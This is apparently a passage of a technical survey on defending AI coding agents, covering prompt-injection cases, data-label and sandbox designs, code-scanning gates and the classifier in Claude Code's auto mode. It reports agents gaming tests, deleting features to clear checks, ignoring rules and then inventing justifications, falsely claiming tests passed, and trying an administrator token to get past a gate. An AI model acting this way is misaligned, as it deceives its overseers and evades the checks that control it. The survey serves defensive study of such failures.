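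Suppose an issue contains an instruction to publish a file of secrets in a comment, and the model obeys. The framework lets the model read the file but then treats the rest of the run as private, so it blocks the comment even if the model doesn't notice the attack. The developer can make such blocks final or let a person approve the action. By default, the framework also hides untrusted text from the main model and sends it to a quarantined model.

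Another, riskier default is that the framework treats a data source as trusted and public if the developer forgets to label it. The policy check still runs, but data from that source won't cause it to block anything. Microsoft is considering making unlabelled sources untrusted instead. It also acknowledges that the labels can be too restrictive, because one untrusted issue makes the rest of the run untrusted unless the developer removes it from the context.

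The agent in Microsoft's example can classify an issue and comment on it, but it can't use the issue to fix the bug, because that would require writing a file after reading untrusted text.

### Attack rates and completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES in 2025 on AgentDojo, one of the benchmarks Shi and colleagues used for Progent. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent with no policies. With the policies on, none succeeded against either the ordinary agent or one using FIDES, but the FIDES agent could still do more legitimate work. It completed 52.5% of the banking tasks, while the ordinary agent completed 37.5%, down from 98.8% without policies.

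Garby and colleagues repeated the banking tests in 2026 with newer models. With its policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed only 37.5% of the tasks, about half as many as without them. Their own agent, written in LLMbda, completed roughly twice as many tasks as CaMeL did with policies, and attacks on it succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. Both successful attacks were on a task in which the user asked the agent to pay a bill as described in a file, which the attacker had replaced. Tracking the source of the data can't settle whether to make that payment, because the user has told the agent to follow the file.

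In 97 of the benchmark's 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack required a tool that the user's task would never call, so fixing the plan in advance was normally enough to stop it. Only the other 47 combinations really tested the policies. A high score on this benchmark may therefore be weak evidence that a system tracks data well.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that the loss of usefulness will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. This is plausible for failures caused by bad plans. In Costa and colleagues' tests, a stronger reasoning model doubled FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with policies, from 8% to 16%. But the two models that Garby and colleagues ran with CaMeL's policies enabled each completed 18 of 48 task runs, which suggests that the policies set the limit. A better model can't complete a task if the policy forbids a required step.

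In a test with newer attacks, an agent protected by CaMeL completed far fewer legitimate tasks than one protected by a filter. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) found that a selection of older AgentDojo attacks no longer worked on a recent model, even without a defence, and generated new ones. These succeeded in 17.5% of cases with no defence and in 2.5% with CaMeL, but the agent with CaMeL completed only 27.5% of legitimate tasks. With PromptArmor, a filter that relies on a model's judgement, 7.5% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 90% of legitimate tasks. All the rates are multiples of 2.5%, so the test may have had as few as 40 cases. The difference between 2.5% and 7.5% could therefore be due to chance, but the difference in completed tasks is too large for chance to explain.

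Separation also takes more compute. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applied both designs to agents that operate a computer through its screen. A CaMeL-style agent used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended one. A FIDES-style agent used 29.6 times as many because it sent the whole history to its planner again at every step.

### Labels for shell commands

A coding agent's shell commands are harder to label than AgentDojo's tools, because their effects are less predictable. Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *Flowsh*, extend the labels to the shell by observing what each command does:

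1. Flowsh runs the command in a sandbox. A monitor in the kernel records which files the command opens, and a proxy records which servers it contacts.
2. It combines the label of the agent's prompt with the labels of all those files and servers. The result is the command's own label.
3. The proxy checks each network request against the policy before sending it, because nobody can take back data once a server has received it.
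4. Flowsh holds file changes in a temporary layer until the command ends. It then applies them if the policy allows, or asks the user to accept or reject all of them together.
5. It stores the label with each changed file, so that later commands and sessions inherit it.

Unlike a fixed allowlist, these labels can distinguish a harmless request to a public website from one that may carry confidential data.

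In the newest comparison, Kim and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office and research tasks and on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks. They assumed the worst case, in which an attacker controls everything the model writes as soon as an injection reaches it. The attack figures therefore measure only enforcement. In the runs summarised here, nobody was available to approve exceptions.

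| Safeguard | Successful attacks | Office and research tasks completed | Terminal-Bench tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox that allows everything | 51 of 51 | 94.1% | 77.9% |
| Sandbox modelled on Claude Code's settings | 3 of 39 | 76.5% | 64.8% |
| Strict sandbox | 0 of 39 | 47.1% | 2.2% |
| Labels without shell monitoring | 0 of 32 | 35.3% | 21.3% |
| Flowsh | 0 of 40 | 58.8% | 61.8% |

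Of the three safeguards that stopped every attack, Flowsh completed the most tasks. With an ideal approver available, it completed 67.8% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and needed 0.4 approvals per task. The fully open sandbox completed 77.5% but needed 9.7 approvals per task, because it couldn't itself establish that any action was safe. Flowsh made tasks take 17% to 34% longer.

These results are less conclusive for coding than they look, because all the attacks were on the office and research tasks. The Terminal-Bench tasks began with files labelled trusted, so Flowsh's high completion rate there doesn't show how well it would do on coding tasks that involve untrusted content, such as a stranger's bug report. On the office and research tasks, when run without approvals, Flowsh completed all 18 runs that involved only trusted data, but only 12 of the 33 that involved untrusted data.

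The test settings also labelled package registries as trusted, so in the example task Flowsh would treat a hostile package as trusted. The package's code could then change protected files as long as the command had read nothing untrusted. Flowsh's protection therefore depends on whoever assigns the labels judging correctly which sources to trust.

### GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub takes a simpler approach in Agentic Workflows. The agent itself reads issues and web pages, and GitHub separates it from everything that holds authority. GitHub assumes the agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't and will abuse the channels it is allowed to use.

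By default, all parts of an automated job on GitHub can access the same tokens. GitHub therefore runs the agent in its own container, which holds no secrets, and keeps the tokens in other containers. A proxy holds the token for the language model and forwards the agent's requests to the model. A gateway starts the MCP servers and holds their credentials. The agent can reach the internet only through a firewall.

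The agent's writes also wait, in the buffer described earlier, until software has checked their type, number and content.

GitHub's design guarantees that the agent can make only the types of change the workflow's author allows, as long as the agent cannot escape the container or reach a write credential, and the checks work correctly. The agent can plan freely, which suits debugging, and nobody has to label every file.

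An agent without credentials may still be able to read private code and leak it in a comment it is allowed to post. The GitLost attack exposed private data from this kind of agent. A check on the type and number of writes would not detect such a leak, and a filter for secrets may miss ordinary private text. GitHub plans to add policies based on whether a repository is public and on the role of the person who wrote the text, which would bring the product closer to both the privilege-drop rule and FIDES.

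GitHub also traded some isolation for usefulness. Coding requires compilers and other programs, and installing them again inside the container would have duplicated existing set-up and meant opening the firewall to more destinations. GitHub instead gives the agent a read-only view of the host machine's files, with selected folders replaced by empty ones. The agent can still read any sensitive folder that nobody thought to replace. GitHub logs network connections, model requests and tool calls so that it can reconstruct what happened if an agent misbehaves.

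### The example task

When an agent fixes a bug, its next command often depends on what the last test printed, and the fix itself has to be based on the issue. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) argues that designs that plan everything first are poorly suited to such data-dependent tasks.

A strict two-model design could still attempt the fix with a fixed plan. The quarantined model would read the issue and write a patch (a set of changed lines), then the system would run the tests and open a pull request. The issue could not add a step that uses the deployment token. But the tests would run code written by a model that had read hostile text. Code can do anything its environment permits, so that text could still determine what the system does. The guarantee holds only if the tests run in a sandbox without credentials or an open network connection.

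Hu and colleagues designed Twin Agent for this situation and tested it on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real GitHub issues, to which they added injections. An Explore Agent reads the issue but can't execute anything. A Safe Agent edits the code and runs commands but never sees the issue. At each step, the Explore Agent looks at what the Safe Agent has done so far and may send it a short hint about what to do next. Software limits the length of the hints, and a detector blocks any that look like injections.

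Hu and colleagues report that this prevented the attacks while keeping task completion high. The design's security depends on their observation that successful injections against the latest models tend to be long. The length limit is deterministic, but the claim that no short hint can mislead the Safe Agent is empirical and could stop being true. An attacker might need only a short, ordinary-looking hint to use a certain package. Command output also goes straight to the Safe Agent, so text printed by a malicious package would bypass the hints.

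| Design | What reads the issue | What reaches the part that can act | What a hostile issue can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models | The quarantined model | A reference to the patch | Put a flaw in the patch |
| Twin Agent | The Explore Agent | Short hints | Suggest a harmful fix |
| Flowsh | The coding agent | Everything, with labels | Influence any edit inside the project folder |
| GitHub Agentic Workflows | The coding agent, in a container without secrets | Proposed changes of allowed types | Put a flaw or private data in an allowed change |

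All four can prevent the issue's text from triggering use of the deployment token if the developer sets them up correctly, but none can guarantee that the fix is right. The developer has asked for a change based on what a stranger wrote, so the stranger's text has to influence the code. The issue might describe a real bug but recommend a fix that removes a security check. An agent that follows the recommendation breaks no rule about which actions may run, and only tests or a reviewer could catch the mistake.

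It therefore makes sense to treat everything the agent produces after reading the issue as untrusted, including the patch and the text of the pull request. The agent can work freely inside a compartment with no access to anything valuable, and the security boundary moves to the point where its changes leave the compartment.

### When one agent trusts another's summary

A team could follow AWS's advice by having a read-only agent summarise the issue for the agent that makes the changes. This gives little protection if the summary is free text. Willison warns that a malicious prompt can make one model pass the same injection, or a modified version, to the next. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes a similar attack, in which an instruction planted in a database passes from one agent to another.

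The main agent might even trust the summary more than it would have trusted the issue, because the summary comes from another agent rather than an unknown person. Summarising also removes warning signs such as odd formatting or an unfamiliar author. If the main agent has been told to be suspicious only of outside content, it may accept the summary because it no longer looks like outside content.

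A summary should therefore keep the label of the text it came from. Microsoft's Agent Framework does this by treating everything the quarantined model writes as untrusted. The main agent can show the summary to the user, but the policy can still block any sensitive action that depends on it.

Restricting the reading agent's output format also helps. If the agent can return only the name of the affected file and one of five bug categories, it has hardly any room to pass on an instruction. Software can check that the file exists and that the category is on the list, but not that either is correct. A hostile issue could still direct the main agent to the wrong file, so actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting the file, need to be checked against something the attacker did not write.

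## Gates on the code the agent writes

Permission rules, sandboxes and egress allowlists are gates on actions, which stop an agent from doing certain things. A gate on products lets the agent finish its work but keeps the resulting code out of the shared repository or production until it passes certain checks. The checks are the same whether the agent that wrote the code was hijacked, careless or working well. This kind of gate addresses bad code, the harm that limits on access cannot rule out, but it doesn't stop the agent from deleting files or leaking secrets while it works.

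In a gate on the code an agent writes, checks examine each change and report a pass or a failure, and the pipeline or hosting service refuses any change without a pass. This rule is enforced deterministically, but the checks find only the flaws that their rules describe.

### From the editor to the protected branch

AWS places its controls at two stages. Author-time controls work in the developer's editor, while the agent still has the task in its prompt. Build-time controls run in the pipeline, after the agent has committed its changes to the repository.

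Early checks are useful because the agent can fix what they find. Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, gave Claude Code 25 pull requests with planted defects, most of them violations of a project's own rules. Its largest model, Claude Fable 5.1, produced a working repair in 45% of runs when it had to find the problems itself, and in 93% when an outside checker reported where each violation was and what a repair should achieve. Wynter's company sells the checker. The pipeline has to repeat any check made in the editor, because an agent or a developer can skip it there.

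AWS recommends running four scans in a fixed order, and a failure in any of them stops the pipeline. Secrets detection comes first because it takes the least compute. The set also includes tests.

| Check | What it looks for | What can pass anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Secrets detection | Keys, passwords and database addresses in the code | A password with no recognisable format |
| Static analysis | Patterns of insecure code, such as a database query built from user input | A flaw that no rule describes |
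| Dependency check | Packages with published vulnerabilities | A malicious package that nobody has reported |
| Infrastructure rules | Unencrypted storage, public access or overly broad permissions in files that define cloud resources | A permission that the rules allow but the service does not need |
| Tests | Wrong results on chosen inputs | Wrong results on other inputs |

A pipeline check for secrets can run too late. When the agent pushes a branch to a public repository, it publishes any secrets in that branch before the pipeline starts, so the scan has to run before the code leaves the machine.

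Severity thresholds determine how a gate responds to each finding. AWS suggests blocking critical findings, requiring a justification for high-severity ones and tracking medium ones. It also suggests making failures binding on the main branch but advisory on work-in-progress branches. The gate therefore depends on the scanner rating flaws correctly as well as finding them, because a serious flaw rated as medium does not stop the merge.

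The last gate is branch protection, which the hosting service enforces. The service rejects direct pushes to a protected branch and allows a pull request to merge only after the required checks have passed and, if the team requires it, another person has approved it. This guarantees that no change reaches the branch without passing the checks, as long as the agent cannot alter the checks or the protection settings and nobody with permission to bypass them does so.

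Someone also has to turn the requirements on. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) examined agents' pull requests that changed both application code and deployment files. Between 43.1% and 56.2% of these pull requests were merged without outside review, with a median merge time of under 31 minutes.

### How many flaws scanners miss

*Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) tested scanners against the judgement of trained reviewers, who labelled 1,080 code samples written by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Each coding task was designed to provoke one kind of flaw, and 39% of the samples contained the flaw their task targeted. The scanner CodeQL found 34% of the flawed samples, and Semgrep found 54%. These figures include the 30% that both scanners found, so a gate that blocks code that either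 one flags would catch about 58%.

A pass from either scanner is weak evidence that code is free of flaws. About 30% of the samples that Semgrep passed were still flawed, as were about 32% of those that CodeQL passed. Merging only code that one of these scanners had passed would have reduced the share of flawed code from 39% to around 30%.

Other tests give very different miss rates. *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (Tal, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested Snyk's scanner on 108 vulnerabilities in 20 web applications, and the scanner missed 19. Some of the vulnerabilities came from demonstration programs, and AI assistants had planted the rest on request. *Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026) used a solver to prove 90 flaws in model-written code, and six scanners together missed 88 of them. In Wynter's study, nine free tools in their standard configuration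 missed 23 of the 31 planted defects.

| Study | Flaws | Scanner | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tal and colleagues | 108 vulnerabilities in web applications | Snyk Code | 18% |
| Firouzi and Ghafari | About 420 flawed samples, many kinds | Semgrep | 46% |
| Firouzi and Ghafari | The same samples | CodeQL | 66% |
| Wynter | 31 planted defects, mostly breaches of project rules | Nine free tools together | 74% |
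| Blain and Noiseux | 90 flaws, mostly integer overflow | Six tools together | 98% |

The range is wide mainly because the studies cover different flaws. In most of Blain and Noiseux's, a program calculates how much memory to reserve, but the result is too large for the computer's number format (an overflow), so the program reserves too little. The tools had no rule that covered this. The proofs show that some input value causes the overflow, but not that an attacker could supply that value in a real program. Wynter's defects include data-layer code that depends on a web page, which is wrong only because the project forbids it. A standard scanner has no rule for that unless the team writes one.

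Two of the research teams also have a commercial interest in their results. Everyone on Tal's team works for Snyk, and Blain and Noiseux founded a company with a rival analyser. The study by Firouzi and Ghafari has no such conflict, but its samples are short and come from an older model. None of these rates carries over directly to a current agent working in a large repository. Still, the studies all indicate that a clean scan is weak evidence of secure code, particularly for flaws that depend on a project's own rules.

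Scanners and models also miss different flaws. Tal and colleagues combined scanning with a security review by Claude Code and found 101 of the 108 vulnerabilities.

### Code that passes its tests

Ordinary tests check whether software works, and insecure code often passes them. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, built 450 tasks from 150 known vulnerabilities. They removed the vulnerable code from each project, described its function without mentioning security, and asked an agent to rewrite it. Hidden tests then checked separately whether the new code worked and whether the old attack still succeeded.

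The six models wrote working code in 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks. The best, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that both worked and was secure in only 25.1% of them. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 89.1% of implementations worked and 24.7% both worked and were secure, so about 72% of its working code was vulnerable. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) had found a similar share, over 70%, on other tasks.

In one task, Kimi K3 wrote a component that imports settings from an uploaded archive. It used a file reader that treats the upload's contents as safe. The component passed the model's own 33 checks and all 14 hidden functional tests, but failed all four security tests. Two other models used the safe version of the same reader. A gate consisting only of functional tests would have let Kimi K3's component be merged.

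The 25% figure overstates the danger of routine work, because every task reproduces a place where a real project had gone wrong, and Wu and colleagues favoured difficult cases. But like most requests to a coding agent, the tasks included no warning that security mattered.

Code that passes its tests can also be unfit to merge. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports on a review by maintainers of three open-source projects, who judged patches by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. They would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests, even after the study adjusted for how they rejected some human patches that had in fact been merged. Some of the rejected agent patches were only poor in style, but others broke other code or failed to fix the bug.

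A test suite can also pass a wrong patch or fail a correct one. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) checked test suites using plausible but wrong patches and correct patches that differed from the original fix. It rejected 30.0% of the suites for passing a wrong patch and 17.6% for failing a correct one. The first figure is a lower bound, because other suites may pass wrong patches that were not tried.

### What weakens a gate

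#### Tests and workflow files

An agent that can edit the tests can make them pass without fixing the code. The pipeline can prevent this by running the existing tests from the protected branch instead of the agent's copies. OWASP also recommends a check that flags deleted tests and any drop in the number of assertions (the statements that compare a result with the expected one).

A sensible rule lets the agent add tests but requires approval before it changes or removes one. A ban on all test edits would go too far, because many of the tests agents add are useful. According to *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026), 23% of agents' commits add or change test files, compared with 13% of other commits. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) planted small bugs in code that agents had patched. The agents' new tests caught 68.1% of these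 bugs, and the existing tests in the same files caught 45.6%.

Protecting test files does not stop an agent from fitting its code to the tests. In *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 impossible tasks by writing special cases for the failing test, without editing any test files. Extra tests that the agent cannot read make it harder to pass this way.

Workflow files, which define the pipeline's jobs, need the same protection, because an agent that edits one can remove a scan. *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (2026) cites a study by Ghaleb that found such edits uncommon. OWASP recommends assigning these files to named owners whose approval the hosting service requires to change them. It also advises pinning every outside component a workflow uses to an exact version, because a version label can later point to different code.

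#### Deleting the feature

A check that looks only for violations will accept a change that removes the code containing them. Agents in Wynter's study often made such changes. Without the checker, Claude Fable 5.1 cleared the defects by removing the new feature in 44 of 125 runs. It still did so in 17 runs when given the checker's findings, but in none when the checker also reported deleted files. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the same addition reduced deletions from 29 runs to 2. Reporting deleted files is a simple fixed rule, but someone had to anticipate that agents would delete code to clear the defects.

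#### Exceptions by habit

False alarms make a blocking gate harder to enforce. In Firouzi and Ghafari's data, Semgrep flagged about 31% of the secure samples and CodeQL about 11%. If a gate wrongly blocks a third of sound changes, developers will constantly ask for exceptions, and whoever grants them may stop reading the findings. AWS requires documented approval for each exception and warns against gates that become obstacles that teams bypass. Software can limit an exception to one finding and make it expire, but it cannot ensure that the person who granted it had a good reason.

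#### Invented package names

An attacker may already have registered a package name that a model invents. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, tested a related case by planting a file that recommended an invented package. Three agents encountered the file in 45 runs, and an agent added the package in only one. The sample is small, and the test measures how often agents follow bad advice, not how often they invent package names.

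OWASP suggests refusing packages younger than a set age. This stops a name registered last week, but not one that an attacker registered early and left unused. A curated registry, which contains only approved packages, is stronger. It guarantees that nobody can install an unapproved package, as long as it is the only source the agent and the pipeline can reach. AWS proposes putting an MCP server in front of such a registry, but an agent with a shell could still download from the public registry unless the egress allowlist excludes it.

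That network rule is a gate on actions. It is needed because the agent may already have run a hostile package on the developer's machine by the time a dependency check in the pipeline rejects it.

A lockfile lists the exact version of every package, usually with a hash of its contents. It prevents an approved package from changing unnoticed between builds. An agent that can add entries to the lockfile can still bring in a new package, so changes to the file also need approval.

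| Weakness | Rule that closes it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes or weakens a test | The pipeline runs the protected copy | Code fitted to the test |
| The agent edits a workflow file | An owner must approve the edit | An owner who approves without reading |
| The agent deletes a feature to clear a finding | A check reports deleted files | A feature that remains but no longer works |
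| The agent invents a package name | A curated registry is the only source | An approved package with an unknown flaw |
| A package changes after approval | A protected lockfile with hashes | A flaw in the locked version |
| People grant exceptions by habit | None; software can only limit their scope and duration | The judgement of whoever grants them |

### A change that passes every check

Suppose the issue in the example task is that exporting customer records fails when a date is missing. The agent fixes this, but it also changes the same function to skip any record it cannot read instead of stopping with an error. The patch contains no secret, no insecure pattern and no new package. The old tests pass because they never included an unreadable record, and the agent's new test for missing dates passes too. The protected branch accepts the change, and customers start receiving incomplete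 exports without warning.

The gate worked as configured. Each check returned the correct result, but none of them tested whether the user wanted the second change.

Unrequested changes of this kind are common. Goel and colleagues examined 6,728 agent patches that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset of SWE-bench. They undid each block of changed code separately and reran the tests. On average, 11% of the blocks in a patch were unnecessary for passing the tests. Of the unnecessary blocks they probed further, 89% changed the program's behaviour, for example by hiding an error on inputs close to those in the task.

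Human developers make unnecessary changes about as often. By the same criterion, slightly more of their code was unnecessary, although a stricter criterion found more unnecessary code in the agents' patches. Some of the code counted as unnecessary may still serve the request in ways the tests do not cover. Test-based gates therefore let extra changes through before agents existed, but the problem is more pressing now because agents produce so many patches.

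A rule can catch some unnecessary changes by flagging edits to files outside the task, but it would miss the export change, which is in the right file. The pipeline could also undo each changed block in turn, as Goel and colleagues did, and remove those that make no difference to the test results. When they tried this with only the tests an agent can see, the method found 67% of the unnecessary code. However, more than half of what it removed was needed, and 11% of the trimmed patches no longer solved the task. The method is therefore better suited to flagging blocks for a reviewer than to deleting them automatically.

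### What a written specification adds

For the export bug, the missing information is that the export must stop at an unreadable record. AWS recommends that people review a specification before the agent writes any code, and that the specification for a bug fix also list the behaviour that must stay the same. Each requirement takes the form "when [condition], the system shall [action]", so one line for the export bug would be "when a record is unreadable, the system shall stop the export and report an error".

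A specification gives the agent knowledge it could not get from the code. In tests by Wu and colleagues, the models secured memory handling in 34.3% of attempts but prevented the exposure of confidential information in only 0.7%. Careful programmers check memory limits routinely, but somebody has to decide which data a response may reveal, and a specification can record that decision. A general reminder to write secure code raised GPT-5.6 Sol's share of working and secure code from 24.7% to 46.2% but hardly helped with information exposure. Reviewers, whether people or models, can also compare the patch with the specification.

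The specification remains advisory because the agent's model interprets it, and nothing in the text can force a particular reading. In Dhuri's experiment, four agents worked on small programming tasks with and without a 278-word file of rules. One rule told them to do exactly what the task asked, and another told them to add a safeguard against duplicate requests, which the tasks did not ask for. Three agents kept to the task, but Codex added the safeguard, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. The study covers few repositories and ran each case once, so it cannot show how often this would happen.

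A sentence in a specification becomes enforceable once someone turns it into a check. *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (2026) describes patches that pass every test but break a rule that only a domain expert would recognise. Discussing such a mistake won't block it next time, but if the team adds a test for it, such as one with an unreadable record, the gate will block any later change that fails that test. The guarantee covers only the tested case, not everything the sentence requires. AWS suggests widening it with property-based tests, which try hundreds of random inputs against one requirement.

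A test can enforce a specification against an agent only if it comes from someone who has read the specification independently. In 11 of its 36 work steps with the rules file, Codex reported that the task was complete and all tests passed, but fewer than half of the hidden tests passed. Its own tests did pass, but it had written them from the same misreading of the specification as the code.

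## Safeguards that rely on a model's judgement

A safeguard that depends on a model's judgement can fail when that judgement is wrong, for example when an agent misreads a specification. Written instructions and training act on the agent's own model. Scanners, classifiers and reviewers use another model to check what the agent reads, what it is about to do or what it has produced.

Testers measure how well a check of this kind works by its miss rate, the share of harmful actions it lets through, and its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless actions it blocks. Both rates depend on which actions the testers chose, so published rates for the same safeguard can differ widely.

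### Written instructions

A steering file or the product maker's system prompt can contain guidance that is hard to turn into a rule about commands, such as a warning that one part of the code is fragile. But the model that is supposed to follow an instruction also judges whether the instruction applies.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collects user reports of agents not following instructions. In one, Claude Code committed changes despite a rule against it in its CLAUDE.md file, then invented a justification when the user objected. In another, it kept editing infrastructure files despite more than 30 pages of rules. Agents can also stop following rules in long sessions, as the context window (the limited amount of text a model can process at once) fills up. People rarely report it when an agent obeys, so these cases show that such failures happen but not how often.

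The counts in Dhuri's experiment with a rules file are small. In part of the experiment, a software gate refused forbidden requests in 5 of 90 steps, and no agent got past it. Dhuri credits the agents for the low number of attempts and the gate for stopping them. One agent ran into the gate seven times while trying to use a destructive operation, and tried several credentials, including an administrator's token from a backup file. In 60 runs with a neutral file and no gate, agents crossed a boundary 4 times.

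An instruction given in conversation can also be lost. If a user tells Claude Code "don't push", the classifier in auto mode treats this as a reason to block pushes. But the classifier rereads the conversation at each check, so it can miss the instruction if Claude Code has removed that message while condensing a long session. Anthropic advises adding a deny rule for a hard guarantee.

### Training against injection

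Developers also train models to ignore instructions in the content they process. In tests by the security company Gray Swan, a single strong prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. For the later Opus 4.7, Anthropic reports about 0.1% for a single attempt and 5–6% after 100 attempts by an attacker who adjusts to what has failed. The two tests may have used different attacks, but the improvement is too large to dismiss.

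If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.1% and n = 100, this gives 9.5%. The measured rate of 5–6% is lower, which is surprising at first because an attacker who learns from failures should do better than one who keeps guessing.

Rounding could explain it. "About 0.1%" could mean 0.05% to 0.15%, and at those rates, 100 independent attempts would have a 5% to 14% chance of succeeding at least once. Or some targets may be much easier than others. Suppose 1.5% of attempts succeed against one target in 15, and none succeed against the rest. The average success rate for a single attempt is still 0.1%, but 100 attempts on each target would succeed against only about 5% of targets, because repeated attempts don't help against the resistant ones.

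The figures for Opus 4.5 support the second explanation. If each attempt independently had a 4.7% chance of success, an attacker would succeed in 38% of cases within ten attempts and 99% within 100. The measured rate after 100 attempts was only 63%, and rounding cannot account for the difference. There is therefore probably a minority of situations in which a persistent attacker is likely to succeed, and a developer whose agent is in one of them is much less safe than the average success rate suggests.

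Results also depend on the setting. VentureBeat reports that none of 200 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt the rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with additional safeguards.

Newer models resist prompt injection better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, the success rate of attacks after 15 attempts in a Gray Swan test fell from 5.5% against Opus 4.8 to 2.0% against Opus 5. Research generally finds that defences do worse against attackers who adapt to them than against a fixed set of attacks.

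### Scanning incoming text

A scanner is a separate model or classifier that examines outside content before the agent reads it. In Claude Code's auto mode, a probe on Anthropic's servers scans web pages, file contents, command output and replies from external tools. If the content looks like an attempt to redirect the agent, the probe adds a warning to treat it as suspect and keep to the user's request.

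The suspicious text still reaches the agent, so this safeguard depends on the probe to detect the injection and on the agent's model to act on the warning. A scanner that removed the text would depend only on detection, but a false alarm would remove material the agent might need, such as a bug report that quotes an attack.

### How auto mode decides

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 for developers who would otherwise turn off permission prompts altogether. It has since become the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and in the editor VS Code. In the original design, each action falls into one of three tiers:

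1. **Safe tools and the user's own rules.** The harness allows tools that cannot change anything, such as file search, and actions that match the user's narrow allow rules. It suspends broad rules, for example one that allows every Python command, because they would keep the most dangerous commands away from the classifier.
2. **Edits inside the project folder.** The harness allows these without a check.
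3. **Everything else.** Shell commands, web requests, external tools, file changes outside the project and the start of any subagent (a helper agent that takes over part of the task) go to the classifier.

Fixed rules therefore decide which actions the classifier judges. Deny rules still apply in auto mode, and writes to protected files, such as settings files, go to the classifier even when the files are inside the project. In the example task, if the developer has allowed the test command by name, the command skips the classifier, so no model examines it before the new package's code runs.

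#### Two stages

The classifier is a language model with a long prompt. An organisation can change three parts of the prompt: which infrastructure to trust, which actions to block and which exceptions to allow. The rest explains how to judge an action. The classifier should judge a command by its real effect, not its wording, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the script's contents count. It should also treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised unless the user has asked for it. A request to "clean up my branches", for example, does not authorise a mass deletion.

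In the first stage, the classifier answers yes or no in a single token and is instructed to block if in doubt. Most actions pass and run immediately. If it flags an action, the same model receives the same text in the second stage, except that the final instruction is changed to have it reason before deciding. The server can reuse most of its computation from the first stage, so the second takes less compute than a new check.

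When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If the classifier returns no usable verdict, Claude Code blocks the action, whereas if a hook crashes, the action normally goes ahead.

Anthropic later added "hard denies" for actions that the classifier should never approve, even at the user's request, such as sending secrets to an outside service. Despite the name, a hard deny still depends on the classifier recognising that an action belongs in this category, which it can fail to do.

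#### What the classifier reads

In the March design, the classifier read only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removed the agent's text because it could mislead the classifier into treating a dangerous action as safe or already approved by the user. It removed tool results because injected instructions usually arrive in them. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to an outside address, and the agent tries to do so. The classifier can reject that tool call without reading the file, because nothing in the user's messages explains it.

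Anthropic also tested other combinations of inputs to the classifier. Adding the agent's text and the tool results made the classifier worse at detecting overeager actions. The classifier had the lowest miss rate when it saw only tool calls, but it then blocked actions that the user had plainly requested.

Because of this restriction, if the agent cancels job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent found the job in a list of the user's jobs or made the name up.

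By November 2026, Anthropic's documentation described a classifier that also reads the project's CLAUDE.md content and, before a command that could discard work, a report of unsaved changes in the repository. Reading CLAUDE.md lets the classifier, like the agent, take the team's written rules into account, but it also means that anyone who can edit the file can influence both.

### The figures from March 2026

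Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 tool calls from its employees' ordinary work, 52 overeager actions from real sessions, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. An employee had refused each overeager action or someone had flagged it afterwards.

| | False alarms, 10,000 ordinary calls | Misses, 52 overeager actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
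| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but also allows some dangerous actions that the first had caught. Anthropic could have lowered the miss rate from 17% to 6.6% by using only the first stage, but that would have blocked one ordinary action in 12.

The 17% is about nine actions. The sample is so small that the true rate for actions of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For example, it might have taken "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the branch's history.

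A miss rate also depends on the policy that defines a miss. In March, the default rules blocked direct pushes to the main branch, but by November they generally allowed them. Approving the same push would count as a miss under the March rules and as correct under the November rules.

### A stress test on ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on ambiguous requests. Its 128 prompts covered four kinds of maintenance work: deleting old branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and removing stored files. The prompts varied in how precisely they named the target, how many objects they might cover and how much damage an error could do. Each test environment contained objects the user could change and similar ones that had to stay unchanged, and an answer key listed which were which.

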